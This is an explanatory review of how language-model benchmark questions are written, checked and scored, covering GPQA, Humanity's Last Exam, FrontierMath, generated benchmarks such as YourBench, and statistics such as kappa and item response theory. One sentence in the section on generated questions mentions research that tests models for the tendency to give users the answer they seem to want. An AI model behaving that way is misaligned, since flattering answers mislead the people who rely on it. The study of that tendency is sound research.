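# Expert-written and generated benchmark questions for language models: realism, difficulty and annotator agreement

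## How benchmark questions are written, checked and scored

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. They put every question to the model, grade each response against an answer or a list of criteria fixed in advance, and usually report the share the model got right. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose one. The scores also influence research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the deep learning boom to one neural network's easy win in 2012 on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images.

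Somebody has to produce the questions, and the way they do it decides much of what the score means.

### Three sources of questions

Some benchmark builders ask domain experts to write the questions, meaning people with advanced training or professional experience in the relevant field. Others use generated questions, which are written by a language model, whether or not a person checks them afterwards. Others collect tasks from real work or questions from real users, such as a bug report in a software project or a query typed into a chatbot.

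Benchmark builders hire crowdworkers, often through an online marketplace, without requiring the subject training that experts have. A crowdworker can write a sound question about a newspaper paragraph or the price of apples, but would struggle to write one about reaction mechanisms in organic chemistry, mainly because they couldn't tell whether the answer was right. Some builders test for subject knowledge before they let anyone write questions. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks, every contributor had at least three years of practical experience, and candidates first had to pass an exam in their field and complete a trial task that a senior annotator reviewed.

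*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that only a third relied on a single source of data. In 43.3% of the benchmarks, the builders wrote at least some items by hand, but this category does not distinguish experts from other writers. The review also found that 42.6% reused data from older benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing material, and 31.2% used data generated with language models.

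A model and experts can also both contribute to the same question. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of the Islamic scholarly tradition, an AI system generated candidate questions, and expert review determined which ones entered the benchmark.

### From instructions to an approved question

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,500 very hard academic questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Their paper includes the instructions they gave at each step, from writing questions to scoring answers.

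The contributors had to write questions that were precise, unambiguous, solvable and hard to look up on the web, with a short answer that a machine could check. Each submission included the question, the answer key (the answer the benchmark counts as correct), a written solution, the subject, and the author's name and institution. A $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The rules excluded open-ended questions, and reviewers gave zero to questions about what is ethical. These rules limited much of what the benchmark could measure. For example, a historian who wanted to test whether a model can weigh two conflicting accounts of a war could only have done so through a question with one short answer.

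The draft then went to several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer could go forward only if every model failed it, but a multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly, since that might be a lucky guess. Keeping only the questions that chosen models fail is called adversarial filtering. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human review. Models therefore scored low at release partly because of this filtering, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge.

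Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees scored each surviving question from 0 ("Discard") to 5 ("Top-Notch") and sent comments to the author. In a second round, organisers and selected reviewers picked the final set. The instructions estimated that a review would take three to five minutes on average, and reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five. In that time, reviewers can judge whether a question is clear, difficult enough and within the rules, but their approval gives much weaker assurance that the answer is correct. Phan and colleagues knew this and added audits and a public search for errors, though experts still disputed an estimated 15.4% of the public set.

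Other benchmarks have fewer questions but more demanding reviews. At least two scientists with PhDs independently reviewed each of the 149 laboratory tasks in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026). To be kept, a task had to earn one of the top two grades for relevance, scientific soundness, accuracy of the grading criteria and overall quality.

A rubric replaces the answer key when a task has no single right answer, as with a memo or an experimental plan. The author lists criteria, the points that a good response should contain, and a grader checks them one by one. Xpertbench averages 17 criteria per task. Rubrics also need editing. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a language model first flagged criteria that looked ambiguous or that combined two demands. A domain expert then decided whether to keep, rewrite, split, merge or delete each flagged criterion, and another reviewer repeated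 the check. Most rubrics took two or three rounds.

Experts may have reviewed an earlier version of a benchmark question than the one published. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 71 experts helped to review 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 rubric criteria, with separate verdicts on task and rubric. The final benchmark has 406 tasks. Experts had commented on 394 of them at some stage, but the builders kept adapting tasks and rubrics without another round of human review.

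### Valid questions and realistic ones

A valid question is clear and answerable, has a correct answer key and follows the benchmark's specification. The IslamicTurathBench checklist gives reviewers tests for these criteria. For example, where scholars disagree, a question must name the source, school or scholar whose position it asks for, so that only one answer is correct.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, sort bad questions into three groups. Some questions are ambiguous. A prompt in a safety benchmark asked, in heavy slang, for a character who was a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". The prompt's writer meant a woman, but models that wrote about an actual bird scored better. Other questions have a wrong answer key. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software probably misread the numeral seven as a three, corrupting the correct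 option. In the third group, the question is sound but the grading program rejects a correct response.

Valid questions can still lack realism, which is how closely questions match what people ask or do in the setting of interest, in content, wording and frequency. For example, the problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are valid, but contestants may not use calculators, so the problem-setters choose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that success on such problems would not predict performance with larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used at least some tasks that the builders had constructed, such as questions about invented conversations.

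### Measuring agreement between reviewers

The simplest measure of consistency between two reviewers is raw agreement, the share of questions to which they give the same label. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 questions. They agree to accept 80 and to reject 6, and each accepts 7 that the other rejects. Their raw agreement is (80 + 6)/100, or 86%.

That sounds good, but two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never read the questions. Cohen's kappa subtracts this effect:

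kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer accepts 87 questions and rejects 13. If they decided at random at those rates, both would accept a question 75.7% of the time (0.87 × 0.87) and both would reject it 1.7% of the time (0.13 × 0.13), so chance agreement is 77.4%. Their observed agreement is 86%, which gives a kappa of (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.38.

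The two figures differ so much because both reviewers accepted most of the questions. Chance alone would produce 77.4% agreement, so the reviewers could exceed chance by at most 22.6 points, and they exceeded it by 8.6. Each reviewer rejected 13 questions, but only 6 of these were the same. If the 86 agreements had been split evenly between acceptances and rejections, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.72, with raw agreement unchanged. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains that kappa is higher when raters use all the categories about equally often.

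Some statisticians regard this as a defect. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly every label was "individual", and although observed agreement was 84.2%, kappa was 0.042. Zec and colleagues prefer AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and comes to about 0.82 on the 100 questions above. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* adds that kappa unrealistically assumes that raters always guess. Reviewers may accept most questions because most questions are good, and kappa does not account for whether they are right.

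This objection is fair, but a benchmark review is meant to catch bad questions, and in the example the reviewers disagreed about most of the questions that either of them rejected. Readers who see only "86% agreement" will miss that, and those who see only "kappa 0.38" may think the reviewers were close to useless. The four underlying counts are more informative than any of the coefficients.

### Difficulty and discrimination

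Models' responses to a test provide further evidence about its questions. A question's difficulty is the share of test takers, human or model, who get it wrong. Its discrimination is how well success on it predicts success on the rest of the test. In this invented example, five models answer three questions, and each cell gives a model's mark on one question.

| | Score on the rest of the test | Easy question | Hard, sound question | Hard question with a wrong key |
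|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | right | right | wrong |
| Model B | 75% | right | right | wrong |
| Model C | 60% | right | wrong | wrong |
| Model D | 45% | right | wrong | right |
| Model E | 30% | wrong | wrong | right |
| **Difficulty** | | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| **Discrimination (correlation)** | | +0.71 | +0.87 | −0.87 |

The two hard questions are equally difficult, so a benchmark builder who looked only at difficulty would keep both. The sound question separates strong models from weak ones, because only the two best models answer it correctly. The broken question has a wrong answer in its key, so the three best models are marked wrong for giving the true answer, while the two weakest are marked right for choosing the wrong one.

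Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, puts the same idea into a formula. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. With a = 2, a model one unit above that point succeeds 88% of the time and a model one unit below it 12% of the time. With a = 0.5 the figures are 62% and 38%, and the question says little about which model is better.

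Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used an extended version of this formula to search for wrong keys. They added a ceiling, the probability that an arbitrarily strong model would match the key, and fitted each question with the ceiling at 1 and then at 0. If the ceiling of 0 fits better, stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones. They applied this method to results from 114 models on seven benchmarks. The language model GPT-5.4, drawing on assessments from several strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong keys.

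The statistics require results from more than five models. Truong and colleagues, who use similar correlations to flag questions, recommend responses from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations. Their method also assumes that the benchmark measures one ability. If it measures several, a good question can correlate negatively with the total score. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) allows for this kind of pattern by estimating which questions favour which models beyond their overall ability.

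Discrimination also cannot help with a question that every model fails, because the models' scores on it do not differ. Adversarial filtering selects for these questions. It also lets broken questions through. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, and the question looks hard. At that stage, only a person who can work out the answer will notice the error.

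### Grading the responses

Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of their scoring. In exact matching, a program compares the response with the answer key. This is easy to run and repeatable, but it can reject a correct answer because of its format. Truong and colleagues give the example of an arithmetic question about popsicles and ice cream bars, with prices written in the form "$0.25". The grader accepted "$7" as the total but rejected "$7.00", so models that copied the question's notation lost the mark.

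An LLM judge, a language model that grades answers, can recognize those two responses as the same. In the review, 17.1% of benchmarks used one for at least some of their scoring, and 13.0% used human ratings. Humanity's Last Exam used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract the final answer from each response and compare it with the key. Phan and colleagues instructed it not to solve the problem itself or argue for any other answer. This keeps the judge from replacing an expert's answer with its own mistake, but it also means the judge will follow the key when the key is wrong.

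### Construct validity

People usually use a benchmark to learn about an underlying ability, such as reasoning or coding skill, that can't be observed directly. Psychologists call such an ability a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. A benchmark with low construct validity can mislead even if all its questions are valid and graded without error.

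*Validity*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change from one run to the next. Its builders took the questions from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are those that had the site in their training data. The scores therefore measure memorization, and more questions of the same kind would only make that measurement more precise.

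Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task used to measure it, and the metric. For GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct number. A model may fail because it misreads the story or makes an arithmetic error, though neither is quite the reasoning being tested. They judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics but advise more caution in extending the result to "logical reasoning".

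Just over half of the papers in the review (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Most (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures depend on judgment calls by the 29 expert reviewers, whose agreement averaged 0.52 on a variant of kappa across the 46 papers they coded twice. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

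Response patterns can show when a benchmark score mixes several abilities. *BenchMIRT*, released by the Allen Institute for AI in September 2026, applies a version of item response theory that allows for more than one ability to the results of 100 models on over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without any information about what each benchmark was for, the analysis produced two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning. BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, usually counts as a safety benchmark, but its scores followed general reasoning much more closely. In one question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, a model also has to keep track of who did what to avoid the stereotype about age. A low score may therefore reflect poor reading as well as reliance on stereotypes.

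Ai2 does not conclude that BBQ is a bad benchmark, and the analysis alone could not show that. According to the Stanford chapter, different theories about the underlying abilities can fit the same responses equally well. Researchers still have to read the questions to decide what a dimension stands for.

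## The case for questions written by domain experts

Supporters of expert-written benchmarks argue that specialists know which problems in their field are hard and which only look hard. Specialists can also write questions that have never appeared online and defend the answers if somebody disputes them. Few crowdworkers can do any of this outside everyday topics.

For most of the 2010s this hardly mattered, because many benchmarks tested whether models could understand ordinary text, and crowdworkers could write questions for them cheaply and in large numbers. Researchers began to have doubts when they looked closely at what the crowdworkers had written.

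### Shortcuts in crowdworkers' questions

SNLI, a benchmark from 2015, tests whether a model can classify a sentence as definitely true, possibly true or definitely false, given another sentence. To create these pairs, crowdworkers read a sentence, such as a photo caption, and wrote one new sentence of each kind.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on this task but hid the caption from it. Without the caption to compare the second sentence to, the classifier should have done no better than always picking the most common label (34.3% accuracy), but it was right 67.0% of the time. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, its accuracy was about 53%.

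The classifier relied on patterns in how the crowdworkers wrote. Many wrote false sentences by using "nobody" or "no", or by saying that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. They wrote true sentences by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Sentences that might be true tended to be longer, because the workers often added a reason or a purpose. Cats appeared often in the false sentences, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

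This let a model score well without comparing the sentences, although it didn't make any individual question wrong. Gururangan and colleagues tested three leading models separately on the pairs their classifier had got right and on those it had got wrong. The best model scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Removing the easy pairs afterwards doesn't solve the problem. If a builder deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that a pair is not a contradiction.

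### Authors copy their instructions

Some of these habits may have come from the instructions given to the workers. The SNLI guidelines included an example about two dogs running through a field. Its true sentence mentioned "animals outdoors", and its possibly true sentence had puppies running to catch a stick. The same devices appeared throughout the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the example had primed the workers, but they couldn't confirm this from one dataset.

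In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 benchmarks. For each one, they found the most frequent word pattern in the examples shown to crowdworkers, then searched for it in the questions the workers then wrote. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and about 60% of the questions.

The range of questions that workers write can be narrow. In MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, every example about duration used the words "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions about duration, although "for how much time" would have worked equally well. In Quoref, which tests whether a model can track who or what a text refers to, 36% of the examples asked for a person's name, compared with 60% of the test questions the workers wrote. In DROP, a test of numerical reasoning, 62.5% of the questions asked how many field goals, yards,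 points, touchdowns or years there were.

Parmar and colleagues compared questions written with and without examples for MC-TACO and Quoref. The dominant pattern was much rarer without examples, so the task alone doesn't seem to explain how common it was, even though questions about duration have to ask about duration.

The pattern affected scores less than one would expect from these percentages. A model trained only on questions with the pattern averaged 55.9 F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on those without it. Training on the full data narrowed the gap, with scores of 56.4 and 52.4. A larger model trained on the full data scored 54.8 and 53.4. On DROP, the model trained on the full data did slightly better on questions without the pattern.

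Parmar and colleagues studied crowdworkers, but nothing in their results suggests that people with doctorates are less likely to copy the examples they are shown. They recommend showing each question writer a different random sample from a growing pool of examples, which would make sense for professors too.

### Why specialists became necessary

By 2021 models had matched or beaten the human scores on most popular tests of language understanding. Bowman and Dahl (2021) report in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that the organisers of the SuperGLUE collection had to leave out most of the submitted tasks because BERT already did as well on them as a majority vote of crowdworkers. Yet the same kinds of models failed simple tests of the same skills.

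Bowman and Dahl thought that experts would struggle to produce enough varied questions and would concentrate on phenomena their field already studied. They were also concerned that researchers would be writing the tests for their own systems. Most of the tasks they had in mind required only fluency in the language, so they preferred to keep crowdworkers and have experts supervise them. In one Chinese project, for example, the organisers improved the data by paying bonuses for examples that avoided overused words.

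That argument is a good one for reading comprehension, but it doesn't apply to subjects like organic chemistry. Once leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, benchmark builders who wanted questions that models would still fail had to use ones that most people can't answer either.

Cost is also a reason to make expert benchmarks difficult. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Paying specialists to write hundreds of thousands of questions would cost too much, so expert benchmarks have to be small, and they need to be hard to be useful at that size.

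### GPQA: experts against outsiders

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A"), a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The question writers held PhDs or were working towards them. Two other experts in the same field tried each question, and the writer could revise it after the first expert commented. Then three skilled people from other fields tried it with unrestricted use of the web.

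Writers earned bonuses when the experts answered correctly and when the outsiders failed. This is a clever incentive because it pays most for questions that require training in the field to answer. A writer who sets a trick question or gets the answer key wrong will probably lose the bonus for the experts' success. A writer who asks for a fact anybody can find in ten minutes loses the bonus for the outsiders' failure.

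*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a paper on infrastructure for running many benchmarks, reports that domain experts scored about 65% and non-experts with web access about 34%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the non-experts gained little from the web, and "Google-proof" was a fair label for people at the time. The experts' score reflects less well on the benchmark, because specialists in the right field disagreed with the answer key about a third of the time. Rein and colleagues put expert accuracy at 74% after setting aside clear mistakes that the experts later recognised as their own.

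Developers usually quote results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the outsiders missed. The 65% figure comes from a wider collection, so it is too low as a human baseline for Diamond. With only 198 questions, a score of 65% also has a 95% margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points either way, so a lead of two or three points over a rival is weak evidence that a model is better.

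### Humanity's Last Exam: experts against models

Phan and colleagues recruited question writers from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the organisations behind the exam, published the final account in Nature as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. Co-authorship was the main reward for most of the 2,500 questions in the public set, because the $500,000 in prizes covered only 550 questions.

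HLE's question writers could collect either reward only after a panel of models had failed their question. GPQA rewarded its writers when fellow specialists could answer their questions, whereas HLE accepted questions without requiring a second specialist to solve them. HLE's prizes went to the questions the organisers judged best, which should have favoured quality, but the organisers chose only among questions the models had already failed.

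A question writer whose draft was too easy for the models could make it harder by requiring more reasoning or a rarer fact. Finding a rarer fact is often quicker, and the rules allowed it. Questions could cover precise historical details, trivia and local customs, and reviewers could accept a handful about films and television. One published example asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another describes a random process on a graph and asks for which kinds of graph it settles into a uniform distribution. Models at the time failed both. The final score combines such questions, although a correct answer to the first mainly shows that a model knows some bird anatomy and the second requires an argument.

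Phan and colleagues knew that a question which merely stumps models may be a bad one, and their instructions to reviewers try to catch several kinds of false difficulty:

- Models often answered correctly once someone had tidied up the typesetting of a formula or replaced an image with text, so reviewers were to fix these things where they could.
- Some questions were hard only because they needed a long calculation or a computer program, and the models on the panel had no such tools. The second-round rubric gave these a low grade.
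- Automatic matching sometimes marked a correct response wrong. Reviewers had to check that the models really had failed.

These precautions address difficulty that comes from formatting, missing tools and grading errors. They do much less about obscurity, and the first-round rubric could even reward it, because a question scored 4 out of 5 if the knowledge was at graduate level "or the question is sufficiently challenging".

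Bowman and Dahl raised a different worry about adversarial filtering. If a benchmark consists of questions that certain models got wrong, a new model can outscore those models simply by making different mistakes. HLE's first results give this only limited support. GPT-4o, which was used to filter the questions, scored 2.7%, and Grok 2, which wasn't, scored 3.0%. o1, which was also used in the filtering, scored 8.0%, close to DeepSeek-R1's 8.5% on the text-only questions. DeepSeek-R1 wasn't used in the filtering, and neither was o3-mini, which scored 13.4% on the text-only questions but may just have been a better model. The questions mostly seem to have been hard for that whole generation of models.

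Phan and colleagues report no score for human test takers, and no single person could sensibly sit an exam covering over a hundred subjects. When they write of a gap between models and "the expert human frontier", they are in effect comparing one model with nearly a thousand specialists, each answering the questions they wrote. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a model's knowledge rivals that of the academic world as a whole, but not whether the model knows more than any given professor.

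The claim that the questions had no copy online also applies only to the time before they were published. The organisers tested for this by running models with and without web search. If a model succeeded only with search, a person checked the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find. They then published the 2,500 questions, and the Nature article lists models released afterwards separately because their builders had access to the data. The organisers also kept a private set, which offers some protection against models that have learned the public questions.

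### FrontierMath: problems with a computable answer

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has kept its questions much more private. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes several hundred original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Only twelve are public, though OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset of it.

Scientific American reports that Epoch hired Elliot Glazer, a recent mathematics PhD, to join the project in September 2024. The first three tiers of problems range from undergraduate to research level, and a fourth is harder. Epoch estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours and that the hardest take days.

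A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits its answer as a short Python function. The function has to return a definite object, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. A program compares this object with the answer key, so grading is fast and does not require a mathematician.

The drawback is that authors can use only problems that end in such an object, while much of mathematics consists of proving things. An author who wants to know whether a model understands a theorem has to find a quantity that seems impossible to compute without it, and the model may still find the quantity another way, for instance by working out small cases and guessing the pattern. A forum post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, makes a similar complaint. Its writer compares FrontierMath with AIME, where every answer is an integer, and finds that such problems usually require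 quite different skills from proof competitions or a mathematician's job. Epoch accepts part of this, noting that its questions "aren't a direct representation of actual math research".

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports on a competition at MIT in which eight teams had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. The teams were made up of about 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts, who could use the internet but not AI. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five problems (22%), all of which at least one team had also solved.

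The near tie supports only limited conclusions. No team had an expert in all four of the advanced areas, and Epoch had chosen problems to suit the participants' background. People might also have gained more from extra time than the model, which needed only 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch tried to adjust for the competition's unusual mix of difficulty levels, which raised the human range to 30–52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini about 37%, when its actual score on the full benchmark was 19%. Epoch's guess of 30–50% for humans is therefore very rough, and it describes small teams of talented people with a deadline. A specialist with a week to work on a problem in their own area might do far better.

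### XpertBench: screening the authors

*Xpertbench*, built at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, was designed to avoid single answers. Its task writers include researchers, lawyers, doctors and accountants. Candidates who passed the entrance exam wrote a trial task under the same instructions as the real ones, so a senior annotator could see whether they understood the job before their work counted. This procedure tests both knowledge of a subject and the ability to write a good task about it, which are different skills.

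The training taught experts to distinguish an exam question from a professional task. Each submission had to describe a work situation, supply the background, specify what the model should deliver and include a reference answer that showed the expected standard. Each expert could submit at most three questions. This limit keeps one person's habits from spreading through the benchmark, but it doesn't prevent habits that all the experts pick up from the same training.

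Two of the instructions are in tension. Authors were to aim for tasks that leading models would probably fail, while the selection panel was to keep typical, frequent tasks and avoid edge cases. A lawyer's typical week includes plenty of work that models already do well, which the first instruction excludes. The best model's score of about 66% therefore doesn't measure the share of professional work that a model can handle, which could be a good deal higher.

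XpertBench also limits how open-ended its tasks can be. The panel dropped tasks whose success depended on subjective preference, and graders must be able to mark every point in a rubric as true or false. A task that asks an adviser to choose between two defensible strategies for a nervous client would be difficult to include. The format still tests much that HLE excludes, such as planning a course of lessons or weighing the risks of an investment.

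Benchmarks described as "expert-written" can include a lot of machine-drafted text. Here, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each rubric from the expert's task and reference answer. Experts then rewrote the draft and gave each point a weight from 1 to 10. At least one more expert in the field reviewed the result, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks.

### How long the questions stayed hard

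When GPQA came out, the best system that Rein and colleagues built on GPT-4 scored 39%. Codesota, a leaderboard site, reports that the leading models of 2026 score about 85% on GPQA's Diamond subset, which it describes as saturating.

Models improved on HLE somewhat more slowly than its builders expected. In early 2025 the builders thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of the year. The Nature article gives 25.3% for GPT-5, and *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on a different reasoning benchmark, cites a top score of about 38% on the public leaderboard in February 2026. Codesota lists 54.0% for Kimi K2.6 in April, but that figure needs some caution because the same page elsewhere puts the best model under 35%. Stronger models have come out since then.

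Scores rose fastest on FrontierMath, where the best models solved about 2% of the problems in late 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives 24% after OpenAI's o3 arrived and 40.7% by the end of 2025. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), reports that models had reached 94% by September 2026.

Some of that rise came from repairs to the benchmark. In October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch thought that models of the time could solve less than 70%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Part of the benchmark's apparent difficulty therefore probably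 came from these errors.

Even so, models went from failing nearly all the problems to solving nearly all of them in about two years. The mathematicians were right about what the models of 2024 would find hard, but they couldn't write problems that stayed hard for later models. This weakens the argument that experts know what is hard, at least if "hard" means hard for the next model. The questions are still useful, because a model that scores 94% on the corrected set has solved problems that take specialists hours, but they no longer do much to distinguish the best models from one another.

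In May 2026 Epoch's Greg Burnham declared classic reasoning benchmarks dead. He argued that new ones must give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and the assumption that human experts do better than the model. Epoch dropped the assumption about human experts in September with FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that were still open in August. Models have to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the format no longer rules out proofs. No one had to write an answer key, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose which unsolved problems were worth including.

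## The case for questions generated by language models

Expert-written questions are expensive and, as FrontierMath showed, may not stay hard for long. Supporters of generated benchmarks argue that experts can't replace these questions fast enough, whereas a language model can write several hundred in minutes, for a few dollars, on any subject that someone can describe or supply a document about.

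### Cheap, fresh and made to order

The low price matters most for benchmarks that nobody would otherwise build. A hospital may want to know which model best understands its own procedures, or a bank may want to test knowledge of one country's pension rules, but neither will recruit a thousand professors to write the questions. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, consider it impractical to have experts validate a benchmark for every field. They suggest that practitioners choose the documents and have a model write the questions. Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025) report in *YourBench* that researchers in agriculture have begun to test models on proprietary documents in this way.

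Generated questions can also be newer than the models they test, so the models can't have memorized them. Shashidhar and colleagues collected 7,368 documents that appeared after 1 March 2025 and had models write more than 150,000 question-and-answer pairs about them. If those questions leak into training data, anyone can generate new ones from newer documents. The new questions won't be exactly as hard as the old ones, so tracking progress requires running the older models on them as well.

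The builder also chooses the topic, the format and, to some extent, the difficulty. This control is convenient, but Shashidhar and colleagues warn that people could generate benchmarks to highlight the strengths of particular models. Because each question costs a fraction of a cent, a company could generate twenty benchmarks and publish only the one on which its own model ranks first.

AI safety researchers took up generated questions early. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, had language models write tests of traits such as the tendency to give users the answer they seem to want. Language models are well suited to writing such tests because nobody has to establish a difficult fact. The researchers choose the trait, and the model only has to write a question with one answer that shows the trait and another that doesn't.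 A chemistry question also needs a correct answer, and later methods differ mainly in where they get it.

### Writing from a document

The answer to a generated question can come from a document. YourBench, an open-source tool by Shashidhar and colleagues, converts PDFs, Word files and web pages to plain text and uses a vision model to describe the pictures. It splits the text into passages, starting a new one where the subject seems to change or the passage gets too long. A model also summarises the whole document, because a passage such as a table may make no sense without its context.

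Several models then receive the summary and one passage at a time, and each writes questions, answers and supporting quotations. The instructions tell them to act as an "expert educational content creator" and to write moderately challenging questions that encourage reflection. The models can choose from ten types of question, including plain facts and false premises, and should write nothing if the passage is only a menu or an advertisement. These instructions would suit a teacher, but a farmer looking something up in the same document would probably ask a shorter and less reflective question, so a benchmark builder who wants realistic questions would have to change them.

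The questions then go through two automatic checks. The first compares the quotations with the passage and drops the question if they don't match closely enough. This catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation may still fail to support the answer. The second check groups questions that mean nearly the same thing, keeps one from each group, and weights it in proportion to the size of the group. A point with five questions therefore gets five times the weight of a point with one. In effect, this treats the points that the models generated the most questions about as the most important in the document.

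Majurski and Matuszek use a simpler procedure. They treat each section of a document as a passage. A model lists the topics in each passage that would test an expert, then writes one question per topic. The model must also explain why its answer is right. This is meant to make wrong answers less likely, and test takers never see the explanation. Each of three documents, including the US government's AI Action Plan, had about 30 passages and yielded 194 to 235 questions.

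Majurski and Matuszek wanted each question to make sense without the document, so they told the models writing the questions to include whatever a reader would need. Some models included too much. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that every model tested scored close to 100%, and Majurski and Matuszek suspect that excessive detail in the wording helped the test takers.

### Having the source in hand

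Both methods rely on the idea that writing a question with the document in hand is much easier than answering it without the document. In one of Majurski and Matuszek's examples, a paragraph about an 18th-century war mentions that French ships defended the fortress of Louisbourg in 1757. The model Llama 3.3 turned this into a question asking for the year, with three other years as wrong options. Llama 3.3 could copy the answer from the paragraph, while a model without the paragraph would have to recall it from training.

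If this holds generally, a generator that can consult source material doesn't have to be as good as the models it tests. That would answer the objection that a model can't write an exam it would fail.

The advantage disappears when the answer isn't in the text. If a generator takes a worked example from a physics textbook and changes the situation, it has to solve the new problem itself, with no solution in the book to check against. YourBench has a similar problem with questions that draw on several parts of a document. It joins passages picked at random, so the generator has to find a connection that may not exist.

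Some hard multi-step problems are easy to write. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors. Few subjects offer problems like this, however, and many generated questions that look like reasoning problems are closer to recall. One asks why a pion, a short-lived particle, can carry the force between a proton and a neutron without being directly observable, and how this fits the uncertainty principle. The textbook passage supports the whole answer, so the generator mainly had to rephrase the passage.

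Documents also leave out much of what practitioners know. An auditing manual may list the checks to run but not the small signs that make an experienced auditor suspicious of a client. If nobody wrote those signs down, questions generated from the manual are unlikely to cover them, and the benchmark will favour models that can recall the manual.

Another risk is that the document becomes the only standard of correctness. Majurski and Matuszek marked one generated answer wrong partly because it described the protective film on stainless steel as chromium oxide, where the textbook had only "an oxide layer". The film is largely chromium oxide, so a chemist would probably have accepted that part of the answer.

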